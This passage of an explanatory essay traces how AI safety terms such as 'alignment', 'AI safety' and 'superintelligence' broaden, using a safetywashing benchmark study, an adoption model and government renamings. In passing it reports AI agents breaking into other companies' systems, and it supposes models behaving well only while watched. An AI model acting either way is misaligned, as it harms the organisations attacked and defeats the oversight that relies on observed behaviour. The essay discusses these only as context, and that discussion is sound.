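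| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded to match human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
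| Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Biased assumptions | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Power-seeking and harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating back the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The results for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena matter most for the word "alignment", because they are common tests of how well a model's answers match human preferences. MT-Bench scores had a 79.8% correlation with the amount of computation used in training, so by this measure a developer could make its models "more aligned" with little more than extra computing power.

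Another case shows that a definition has little effect when nobody enforces it. The benchmark BBQ also includes a set of unambiguous questions, which its makers presented as an ordinary question-answering test for comparison. Scores on that set had a 76.8% correlation with capability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on it as a safety metric.

The study measured the opportunity for safetywashing, not how often it happened or what anyone intended. Its 26 models varied enormously in size, which probably makes the correlations higher than they would be among a few similar models from leading companies. A low correlation also does not make a benchmark good. Some benchmarks are useful despite a high correlation, such as the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy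 across different models, but it is informative when researchers compare methods on a single model.

These figures are for models from 2024 and earlier and should not be applied to current ones. Ren and colleagues, who published the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, recommended that future safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. Their question is still worth asking. The Windows on Theory post of March 2026 reports that models become more aligned as they become more capable, and a reader needs to know whether those measures would have risen anyway.

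### A worked model of adoption

The five steps leave out how many neighbours a label has and how close their work is to it. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much these factors matter.

Suppose that 100 groups do catastrophic-risk work and 900 do adjacent work. The adjacent groups are spaced evenly by how far their work is from the label's meaning, from 0 (nearly the same) to 1 (barely related). Every group would benefit equally from using the label, but the penalty for stretching it rises in proportion to the distance, since reviewers and rivals are more likely to object to an obvious misuse. A group adopts the label if the benefit is greater than the penalty. Let *b* be the benefit divided by the penalty at distance 1. Then the 900*b* adjacent groups at distances below *b* adopt the label, and the catastrophic-risk groups' share of all users is 100/(100 + 900*b*), or 1/(1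 + 9*b*).

| *b* | Adjacent groups using the label | Core's share of users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 53% |
| 0.25 | 225 | 31% |
| 1/3 | 300 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 450 | 18% |

The core's share is also the chance that a randomly chosen user of the label does catastrophic-risk work. If the core groups leave once it drops below 25%, the label fails when *b* passes 1/3, while two-thirds of the neighbours still don't use it. Making a label twice as hard to stretch halves *b*. If *b* fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the core's share would rise from 18% to 31%, enough to keep the first users from leaving.

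The number of neighbours matters too. With 1,800 adjacent groups and the same core, the label fails at a *b* of only 1/6. A word can therefore fail because the field has grown and most of the newcomers do adjacent work, even if what people gain from the word hasn't changed.

In the model, renaming resets the benefit, *b*, to near zero because a new word has no prestige. There are still 900 neighbours, and the cost of stretching is the same unless the new word is harder to misuse. If *b* then rose by 0.05 a year, the core's share would fall below 25% in a little under seven years. With double the cost, it would take a little over thirteen.

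In practice, the benefit would change as the label spread. If the word lost prestige as it became less informative, adoption would slow by itself. For example, if *b* were 0.5 multiplied by the core's share, adoption would stop at about 168 neighbours, with the core still at 37%, and the first users would have no reason to leave. This requires an audience that notices the dilution. LaCroix and colleagues describe audiences that predictably do not, and the word would keep its appeal to them however many groups used it.

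A group may also face fewer objections to using a label as more groups adopt it. One participant in a forum discussion recalled that OpenAI began calling its models "aligned" and that others, such as Anthropic, followed. Once one company has done this, a rival that does the same is unlikely to attract objections. This makes the label more attractive to use, while its fading prestige makes it less attractive, and the model doesn't determine which effect would be stronger.

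The model counts every group equally, although a large company's product launch reaches far more people than a hundred research papers. The core's share of what the public reads could therefore be much lower than its share of groups. The model also treats the core groups as passive. According to Krueger's *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, the people worried about extinction widened "AI safety" themselves. Because they invited neighbouring groups to use the term, it is hard for them to object when another group adopts it.

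### What makes a word expensive to stretch

An explicit name gives some protection against broadening. A company would look foolish if it described a politer chatbot as progress in "notkilleveryoneism". But an ungainly name is awkward for the people who coined it, who have to put it on grant applications and university web pages. In the model, awkwardness lowers the word's value by the same amount for every user, including groups at distance zero, and nobody uses the word if that amount exceeds the benefit. "Existential safety" is a compromise, explicit without being comic. Andrew Critch recommended saying it more often in a comment on Scholl's post, and *Beware safety-washing* suggests it as a remedy for confusion.

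A gatekeeper who can refuse a group the use of a label also helps protect it. Vaintrob's example is Certified Humane, an outside standard for the treatment of farm animals, though she warned that people might game a similar standard for AI. One commenter doubted the comparison because an inspector can check how a farm treats its animals or measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. Vaintrob replied that the right approach to climate or animal welfare is less settled than this implies. Still, an inspector of AI safety work would have to rule on theories that the field disputes, so the gatekeeper's decisions would carry less authority.

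Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, senior researcher on the 2024 benchmark study, has tried a milder gate called an X-Risk Sheet. This questionnaire asks authors who say their paper reduces existential risk to explain how, and to provide evidence that they are doing more than advancing capabilities. A commenter using the name Bird Concept feared that the sheets would produce more safetywashing by pushing researchers with nothing to say about safety into saying something. The commenter compared them to the safety forms that psychology students fill in before running a study, which most students treated as a box-ticking exercise. One paper's completed sheet argued that better AI forecasting could help political leaders deal with global turbulence, a connection so loose that almost any AI paper could claim one like it. Bird Concept, who singled out that example, had spent about two years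 building a forecasting platform for AI questions and had stopped because the work didn't seem to matter for alignment.

TW123, who worked for Hendrycks, answered that people were already exploiting vagueness and social influence. A written claim cannot change with the audience, and it gives critics something specific to attack. TW123 also wanted to require the sheet only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or whose authors want safety funding. That restriction seems essential, because a conference that required a sheet from everyone would teach all 900 neighbours in the model to use the label, whereas a funder that required one only from people claiming the label would make them justify it.

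Any gate also needs people willing to spend time on it. Jimrandomh, another commenter on Scholl's post, thought that attentive people would rarely believe an absurd safety claim, but that the absurdity hardly matters unless there is a backlash. He added that few people have time to criticise the strategies of second- and third-tier AI companies.

The remaining protection against broadening is a threshold that outsiders can test. Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety research as a set of goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". A group whose results come from scaling up its models would have trouble calling them safety research, because anyone could compute and publish the correlation between those results and general capabilities. They argue that verbal distinctions don't offer this protection. For instance, people defend alignment research by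 separating what an AI can do from how readily someone can aim it at a goal, but scores on the usual alignment benchmarks still rise with capability.

A group that wanted a word for catastrophic-risk work could not simply define it by this threshold. Three of the bias benchmarks pass, and most people consider bias a matter of product safety. GPQA and QuALITY fail, although researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise systems that outperform them. Makers of bigger models would find it hard to stretch a word defined this way, but the word would still cover much work on milder harms, because a test excludes only the kinds of work it was built to detect.

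### Watered down or outside the mainstream

Hendrycks thinks these protections have limits. In a forum comment archived in *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*, he replied, as Dan H, to someone who wanted a short phrase for technical work on existential safety. He wrote that a word could both reliably denote catastrophic risk and be mainstream only if the ideas themselves became mainstream. Until then, he said, people should expect the word either to be "watered down for some time" or not to go mainstream.

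Krueger replied that even "catastrophic risk" could be watered down until people applied it to events that kill dozens rather than millions or billions. He thought "existential risk" could be diluted too but was a safer choice. "Existential" is harder to broaden because a disaster that kills forty people plainly doesn't threaten humanity's existence, while "catastrophic" has no natural lower limit.

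In the model, Hendrycks's two outcomes correspond to a high *b* and a low *b*. Outsiders gain little from using a word that few of them admire, so they leave it alone. His proposed solution, making the ideas mainstream, seems to conflict with the prestige argument, which predicts more adopters as the subject becomes more popular. But a public that understood the ideas would also notice misuse sooner, which raises the penalty for stretching the word. If popularity doubled both the benefit and the penalty, *b* would not change. It is uncertain whether the penalty would grow as fast as the benefit, and what has happened to "alignment" since chatbots became popular is not encouraging.

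The dilemma also treats "mainstream" as a single audience. A research funder may need a word that 200 grant applicants and a dozen reviewers understand, whether or not newspapers do. Reviewers who know the field can spot a stretched claim and turn it down. The word is at risk when someone also wants it to win over people who cannot spot such claims. In a forum discussion about describing AI dangers as "accidents" in a survey of AI researchers, one participant pointed out that respondents might agree because they were thinking of self-driving cars, so the wording would produce more agreement, but about a different danger.

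### Whether "any" word will go this way

The argument does not support "any" in the literal sense of no exceptions. In the model, a label with a *b* of 0.02 keeps the core at 85% for as long as nothing else changes. The best real candidate for an exception is "safe" as safety engineers use it. Car makers have a great deal to gain from the word, yet the engineers' meaning was still settled enough for Fearnley and Habli to use as their baseline. The same word has broadened enormously in discussions of AI, where no industry standard binds the speakers. So whether its meaning broadened seems to have depended less on the word than on whether anyone could hold users to the definition.

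A broadened word can also narrow again. Krueger noticed that "AI safety" had returned to its existential sense. According to Dan H, work on self-driving cars had faded at the leading laboratories by the time he wrote, and the decline of that neighbouring field may be part of the reason. Other words have lost bad meanings. Grammarphobia's *On the euphemism treadmill* lists "nice", which originally meant foolish, and "shrewd", which meant wicked. Both became more favourable rather than narrower, so they show only that words don't always get worse.

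A word can also broaden without prestige, as "safetywashing" itself has. People adopt words that are useful to them, and prestige is only the most common benefit. One commenter remembered hearing "safetywashing" often among people working on AI ethics in 2018, four years before Scholl proposed it. Scholl used it for any misleading show of concern for alignment, while in the benchmark study it means capability gains that people present as safety research. In a later forum exchange, one participant was astonished to find another apparently using it for an AI company's internal safety research when that research turns out to be useless or harmful. Nobody wants to be known for safetywashing, but critics of AI companies benefit from having a short word for whatever they object to.

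The claim that safety words broaden once they become prestigious is hard to test, because when a word stays narrow, a supporter can always say that it never became prestigious enough or that it will broaden later. A proper test has to set in advance a date by which the word should have broadened and a measure of prestige that does not depend on the word's breadth, such as the number of grant programmes and job titles that use it. The field has changed its name only a few times, all within one overlapping group of people, which is too little evidence for a universal rule.

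Someone choosing a name can make a more modest forecast for that name alone by listing which neighbouring groups would want it, what each would gain, and who could turn them away. Every year or two, two readers can check the forecast by counting how many of 100 documents that use the word concern catastrophic risk, which gives the share to within about ten percentage points. In the model, a fall from 85% to 50% would mean that *b* had risen from 0.02 to 0.11, a third of the way to the point at which the first users leave.

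## What became of the later replacements

Several terms that followed "alignment" are now old enough to judge. "Existential safety", "AI notkilleveryoneism" and "superalignment" were new names for the work. "AGI" and "superintelligence" are older, but researchers add them to other labels, as in "AGI safety", to show how powerful a machine the work concerns. If prestige leads to broadening, only the popular terms among these five should have broadened.

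### Three new names for the work

Critch and Krueger put "existential safety" in the title of ARCHES in 2020. Krueger explains the term as a response to the dilution of "AI safety", but Critch worried more that people would put off existential risk as a far-off concern. He did not think it was far off, so he made ARCHES explicitly about it, and for about five years he urged people to say "AI x-safety" instead of "long-term AI safety". He also wanted a cause that people could support without belonging to the effective altruism movement. For audiences who did not know the word "existential", he suggested "large scale risk". Krueger still writes "AI x-safety" in his 2026 posts to avoid confusion. The term has stayed narrow, and its users are mostly specialists.

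MIRI used "AI notkilleveryoneism" in March 2023 for a class of problems that, in its view, recent research plans had largely missed. Two months later a blogger published a post titled *AI Notkilleveryoneism* (2023). The blogger was pleased that an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Yudkowsky's response to it, had made the danger easier to discuss, but still felt odd saying that the stakes might be higher than the death of every human, a possibility the word is too literal to cover. Some people who fear misaligned AI but are not confident that it would kill everyone avoid the word because it is too strong. No government institute or major funder appears to have adopted it. It remains informal shorthand among people who already share the worry, and its meaning has hardly changed.

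Unlike "existential safety", OpenAI's "superalignment" had money and publicity from its launch in July 2023, so it should have been a good test of the prestige argument. But OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, had left. The term had named one company's project more than a field, and it lost its sponsor before neighbouring groups had much time to broaden its meaning. Anyone who adopts a company's term risks the company abandoning it, as well as dilution.

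### Two words that fix a scale

Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two AI researchers, popularised "artificial general intelligence" in the early 2000s to separate the pursuit of general ability from programs that do one task. By 2026 the term was in everyday use in the industry, but people set its threshold in different places. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while others require roughly human ability at most intellectual tasks, paid or not. Two groups working on "AGI safety" can therefore have quite different machines in mind. The term also describes a kind of machine without specifying a kind of harm. A commenter who replied to Critch thought "AGI risk" and "AGI safety" were good terms but did not immediately convey the high stakes.

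"Superintelligence" kept a fairly strict meaning for longer. Bostrom's book made it the usual word for a machine far beyond human ability, and the Chinese state news agency Xinhua still used it that way in September 2026. *深读丨美国为何给人工智能改名？* (2026), Xinhua's explainer on why the Americans were renaming AI, describes superintelligence as a very strict academic concept, usually meaning intelligence that surpasses humans across a broad range of cognitive abilities. It concludes that today's large models do not meet that standard.

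### How "super intelligence" came to mean all AI

The explainer was a response to Donald Trump, who told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence". He said "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The next day Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described this as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". A week after the speech, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, and commits the executive branch not to acknowledge the older terms.

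The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever US law already defined as "artificial intelligence", which broadly covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Space.com's article *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* points out that existing technology can now take the new name without any added capability. NASA uses AI for tasks such as steering Mars rovers, so a rover's navigation software now counts as super intelligence in official American usage, although no existing system had met Xinhua's strict definition of the term.

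This is the clearest case of capture among these words, because both the decision and the reasons for it are on record. The White House justified the change on grounds of accuracy, saying that today's systems do more than imitate human intelligence. Trump's own explanation, in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, was that "the word super is the best word of all and it's the simplest". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reports a further aim of improving increasingly negative public perceptions of AI, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Nobody has produced comparable evidence about OpenAI's motives for using "alignment". However, "superintelligence" names a kind of machine and was never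 a label for safety research, so the case bears directly only on labels that contain the word.

Agencies complied quickly. The US standards agency's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* and was last modified the day after the order. NASA drew up a four-phase schedule running into December, including a technical change that it expected to break existing software integrations. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which will include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. In November, during a nationwide halt to flights, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be involved. He replied, "We call it 'SI' around here". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand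 AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, writes that Mullin almost seemed to be joking and quotes several people who mocked him online.

Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the order changes no statute, places no obligations on private parties and contains no penalty. Trump has talked as though it did more. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November he criticised a Fox News journalist for using the old term and wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new one mandatory. That post, reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), is not itself a rule. Trump's science adviser also had until 28 November, 60 days after the order, to send him proposed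 wording for a new legal definition, though only Congress can change the statute.

Private companies have adopted the new term unevenly. Asked whether SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, Elon Musk answered "Yes, we will make that change", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but the document uses the new term only in its title, according to Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

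Other governments have not had to adopt Washington's terms. When the United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI, Washington called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Someone who knew only Bostrom's meaning of superintelligence would take the American name to mean that the talks would cover machines far more capable than people.

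The strict meaning also survives in Congress. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence after the November elections, as well as a temporary pause on advanced AI development. The related bills would apply the pause to systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. A ban that borrowed the executive order's definition would outlaw almost every AI system in use, including rover navigation. So legislators who want the strict meaning now have to spell it out, and the easiest way to signal it is to keep the word "artificial", which Trump wanted to drop.

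### What the five cases show

| Label | Who introduced or popularised it, and for what | Use in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential safety | Critch and Krueger (2020), for keeping humanity's survival distinct from ordinary AI safety | Specialists such as Krueger | Stayed narrow |
| AI notkilleveryoneism | MIRI and bloggers, by 2023, for a name with no room for milder harms | Informal shorthand among people who share the worry | Never widely taken up |
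| Superalignment | OpenAI (2023), for controlling systems much smarter than people | No longer the name of a team at OpenAI | Abandoned before it could broaden much |
| AGI | Goertzel and Legg, early 2000s, for general as opposed to single-task AI | Companies, researchers and the press | Widely used, with a disputed threshold |
| Superintelligence | Bostrom's book, for machines far beyond human ability | US agencies for all AI; researchers and some legislators for the strict sense | Broadened by a government |

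Of the five terms, the popular ones lost precision, and only the obscure ones kept an agreed, narrow meaning. This is roughly what Hendrycks predicted when he said that a precise word would either be watered down or stay out of the mainstream.

There are only five cases, though, and only two of the words became popular. "AGI" is a doubtful example of broadening, since people disagreed about its threshold rather than applying it to milder and milder things. Even if it counts, two out of two is weak evidence. If only 22% of popular words broadened, two chosen at random would both have broadened about one time in twenty. The cases are also not independent, because the same few hundred people argued over most of these words.

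Another problem is that the table includes only terms that somebody remembered. It omits others, such as Colbourn's "AGI x-safety", that never gained much of a following. Adding them would not help test the claim about prestigious words, because they never had any prestige. But it would matter a good deal to someone about to coin a term, since the most common outcome for a new label is probably that few people use it.

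"Superintelligence" also broadened by a route that the adoption model leaves out. In the model, neighbouring groups decide one by one whether a label is worth using. Here a head of state decided for a whole government at once, to improve the image of a technology. Listing the research groups likely to want the word in August 2026 would not have predicted that the White House would adopt it.

### Governments that dropped "safety"

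The order was also a case of taint, the mechanism Pinker described, in which people drop a word because of what they associate with it. Trump disliked the sound of "artificial intelligence", but the term had not become too vague for the administration, which kept its legal definition unchanged. In 2025 the British and American governments had done something similar with "safety".

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the institute's priorities as risks such as AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and says it will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament, in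 *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always" had. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change brought the government into line with what the public expected of such an organisation.

If the government had dropped "safety" because the word had broadened, it should have complained that people could not tell what the institute did and looked for a more exact name for the same work, but "security" is not more exact. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as withstanding deliberate attack. They compare this with sending a message over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the receiver notice accidental corruption. But an eavesdropper can alter the message and compute a new checksum,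 so guarding against one requires a code that depends on a secret key.

Under these definitions, an AI that pursues harmful goals of its own, with no attacker involved, is a safety problem, even when the threat is existential. Kyle still raises this concern in his letter, citing the warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks may come "from the models themselves". Lin and colleagues also use "security" to mean protecting AI systems from attackers, whereas the institute mainly aims to protect the country from people who misuse AI. In this technical sense, the institute's new name leaves out one of its most serious concerns and means something different from the rest of its work.

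Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, was more openly hostile to the old associations. On 3 June 2025 he turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had advanced "under the guise of national security". Yet the center is still responsible for testing models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical-weapons risks, and its duties include looking for backdoors and other covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems. It also gained the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

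Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness, but MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. The list of duties gives some support to both views. Testing remained, but the instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks could leave little room for research on dangers that nobody has yet observed.

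In December 2025, six months after the American change, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and does not mention politics. The idea that political taint played a part is an inference from the timing and from the United States and the UK both belonging to the network. Not all ten members changed their names. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which covers a later meeting in Seoul, still refers to the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute.

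The replacement names are the best evidence that "safety" was dropped because the word had become tainted, rather than because it was vague. It gave way to "security" in London, "standards and innovation" in Washington and "measurement, evaluation and science" in the network. People trying to escape vagueness would hardly choose "measurement", which names no harm. Dropping the word also doesn't answer those who complain that its meaning has been broadened. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) accuses AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of emptying the vocabulary of safety engineering of its meaning. The paper wants to reconnect "safety" with its origins by having democratic institutions decide how much risk is acceptable. Its model is nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year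 per million people.

Broadening still played a part at an earlier stage. Krueger, in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, thinks the Trump administration found it easier to dismiss "AI safety" as wokeness because racial and gender bias had been major targets of the first safety work on language models. In his account, bias became politically toxic, and the hostility spread to research on extinction, which had little to do with it. One participant in a forum discussion was more concerned about voters than politicians. They argued that voters who had come to dislike rules about what chatbots may say would dismiss warnings about extinction as the same policy in a new form, and that nobody can lobby millions of voters to reconsider. A narrow label therefore gives some protection against political hostility as well as confusion, because opponents have fewer unpopular causes to attach to it.

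### Words that regained a narrower meaning

Krueger thinks "AI safety" has narrowed again after broadening, which would mean that dilution can be reversed. He says that by 2026 the field had "come full circle" and was again using the term as shorthand for existential safety. He thinks the discourse around it is not too badly poisoned, and he considers "alignment" the more confused of the two terms.

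This is one insider's impression, and other evidence points the other way. Lin and colleagues observed in 2025 that parts of the AI community still used "AI safety" as an umbrella term. Their example was the International AI Safety Report, which counts malicious use as a safety matter. Krueger himself cites the report's index to show how much the word covers. The most likely explanation is that usage depends on the audience. Specialists talking to each other use "safety" to refer to extinction, while an official report for many governments uses it for almost everything that can go wrong.

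Governments dropping the name "AI safety" may have reduced its dilution. Fearnley and Habli had found that the UK institute listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among its concerns, which makes it hard to accept Kyle's claim that its priorities had always been the same. After the renaming, the institute stopped focusing on bias, which moved to other government programmes. This brought it closer to catastrophic-risk work, though under a less apt name, and left one fewer large body using "AI safety" for milder harms. In the adoption model, if 100 of 225 neighbouring groups gave up a label, the core's share of its users would rise from 31% to 44%. Nobody has counted whether anything like this happened.

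"Alignment" shows weaker signs of the same thing. The companies that signed the White House accord promised to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and in use. They listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and also promised to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. They did not list politeness or bias. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's AI company and Nvidia all signed, so the list comes partly from companies that critics suspect of diluting the word.

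Recent events probably explain the emphasis. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Such incidents may help meet Hendrycks's condition that the ideas themselves become mainstream, because the public can grasp an AI that hacks a company without permission more easily than a thought experiment about a superintelligence. Hacking also has nothing to do with whether a chatbot is polite.

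But the looser meaning is still in use. In March 2026, Windows on Theory counted a model's adherence to its developer's specification as a measure of alignment. The accord is voluntary, and its commitments leave the meaning of "alignment" open. That may matter because the signatories also promised to bring in an outside auditor to assess whether their controls work as intended, and an auditor cannot do this for "alignment" without deciding what to measure. Auditors who look for concealed aims and unauthorised access will define the word more precisely than its first users did, while auditors who accept scores for helpfulness and compliance will make the product-safety meaning official.

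## What a precise new word must separate, and whether it can

An auditor who checks a company's promises about "alignment" must first decide what the word excludes, and anyone coining a replacement must decide the same for the new word. A precise word is worth having if people with different views of AI would roughly agree on what it covers, and if the distinction keeps them from making mistakes.

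### Krueger's case for a narrow "alignment"

Krueger noticed that people in the field used "AI alignment" and "AI existential safety" interchangeably. He found three uses of "AI alignment":

- how to get AI systems to do what we want
- how to get AI systems to *try* to do what we want
- a new name for AI existential safety, and for the community of people working to prevent AI from causing human extinction

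He wanted "alignment" to mean only intent alignment, which is getting AI to try to do what we want. Defining it as getting AI to do what we want seemed too broad to him, because most AI research has that aim, and he thought "AI engineering" was a good enough name for it. He added that machine-learning researchers find it annoying when safety people act as if nobody else cares whether systems work. Using "alignment" for the whole effort to prevent extinction has a different fault, since it suggests that intent alignment is the only way to prevent it.

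Krueger gave four reasons for keeping the two apart. First, a moderate improvement in intent alignment might mainly increase demand for AI. Suppose a bank gives an AI agent ten tasks a day and the agent disregards its instructions on one in five. If better training cuts that to one in 500, and the bank then gives it 10,000 tasks a day, the failures rise from two a day to 20. Second, he thought that even perfect intent alignment might not be enough. If everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow, he wrote, "the world might end by noon", although nobody's intentions would have changed. Third, governance and international coordination can reduce the risk without any technical work. Fourth, some technical work reduces the risk without changing what an AI is trying to do.

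The last two reasons are hard to dispute and are enough to show that the terms mean different things. The reason about demand is a forecast, and someone could accept the distinction while still expecting better alignment to help.

Krueger thought the field could not cleanly say which technical research belongs under "existential safety", and he welcomed arguments about that. He advised using the term for the problem and for the community it motivates, and describing each technical project by what it does.

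### What the loose word hides

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger lists the errors that he thinks the loose use of "alignment" invites. One is treating an AI that seems aligned as one that has been shown to be aligned. He calls the difficulty of showing that an AI is aligned the assurance problem. Developers train a model by trial and error, which he compares to teaching a dog tricks with treats. Because they don't program the model's goals, they find it hard to work out what those goals are. He thinks assurance could be a much harder problem than alignment itself.

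People also call models simply "aligned", although every model misbehaves sometimes and nobody knows how much misbehaviour is tolerable. The word doesn't distinguish tools from agents either. A translation app only has to translate when asked, but an agent that acts on its own initiative needs a much better grasp of its owner's values, particularly if the owner cannot take control back. Krueger expects such agents to become popular before anyone can show that they are trustworthy.

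Another error is to assume that current techniques will work on superintelligent systems. A smarter system might behave well only because it knows that people are watching. Companies also plan to have AI build its own successors, so the eventual system may be very different from the ones researchers tested. The last error is to assume that solving alignment would prevent catastrophe, because an aligned AI might still cause one while serving a company or a small group.

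A word that meant only intent alignment would help with the last error, because it plainly leaves open whose intentions the AI serves. It would do much less about the others, because a company could still call its model "very intent-aligned" on the same weak evidence, without saying how often the model fails or whether the training would work on a more powerful one.

The narrow meaning is also hard to keep to. In the same post, Krueger describes intent alignment as "the AI behaves as intended", which is closer to the use he had earlier rejected as too broad. A model could behave as intended in every test while trying to do something else.

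### Christiano's separation of the technique from its uses

Christiano's reason for precision has more to do with public opinion. He works on intent alignment mainly because he thinks AI systems without it might cause an irreversible catastrophe, and he put the total risk at around 10–20%. Existing models are useful for testing ideas because they often do things their designers did not want. But companies also use alignment techniques to make chatbots extremely cautious, and he feared that people frustrated by those chatbots would turn against the research.

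Christiano therefore separated the technique from the decisions people make with it. If alignment research succeeds, a developer will be able to decide whether its system writes sexual content or comments on politics. Developers could choose differently, customers could pick the product they prefer, and legislators could set limits. As an alignment researcher, he takes no side on those choices. He pushes for only one decision, which is that developers should not build and deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone.

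Commenters thought the backlash had already started. One recalled that Stability AI had delayed a version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to retrain it without sexual images, and knew of somebody who had responded by buying an expensive machine to train their own version. Another complained that alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics". Christiano answered that honesty and helpfulness were each a bigger part of the alignment work on ChatGPT than political correctness.

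A commenter raised a harder objection, that some hostility to the technique itself might be reasonable. If alignment makes AI obey its designers, it could concentrate power in a few companies or governments. Christiano replied that people with this worry should oppose the harmful applications, or AI development altogether, instead of hoping that nobody can control AI. I think his distinction between a technique and its uses survives the objection, because someone can accept it and still oppose the technique for the uses they expect.

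Even this careful distinction confused two readers on a specialist forum, who said they had taken his headline to mean that alignment has nothing to do with present-day problems. He meant only that the research is distinct from what companies currently use it for.

### The case for counting all harms together

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reject the idea of a separate field for catastrophic risk under any name. Under the Safety Conception they propose, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. On their view, research on biased algorithms, privacy breaches and loss of control belongs to one field, whose members should publish in the same venues and advise governments together.

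They compare their definition with two rivals. The Catastrophic Conception limits AI safety to catastrophic risks from future systems, and the Engineering Conception limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering. They judge each by whether it explains why the recognised branches of AI safety belong together, and whether adopting it would help reduce harm.

Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini see no deep connection between those experiments and extinction in particular. Language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in their training text. A definition limited to catastrophe would therefore exclude much of what people already call AI safety.

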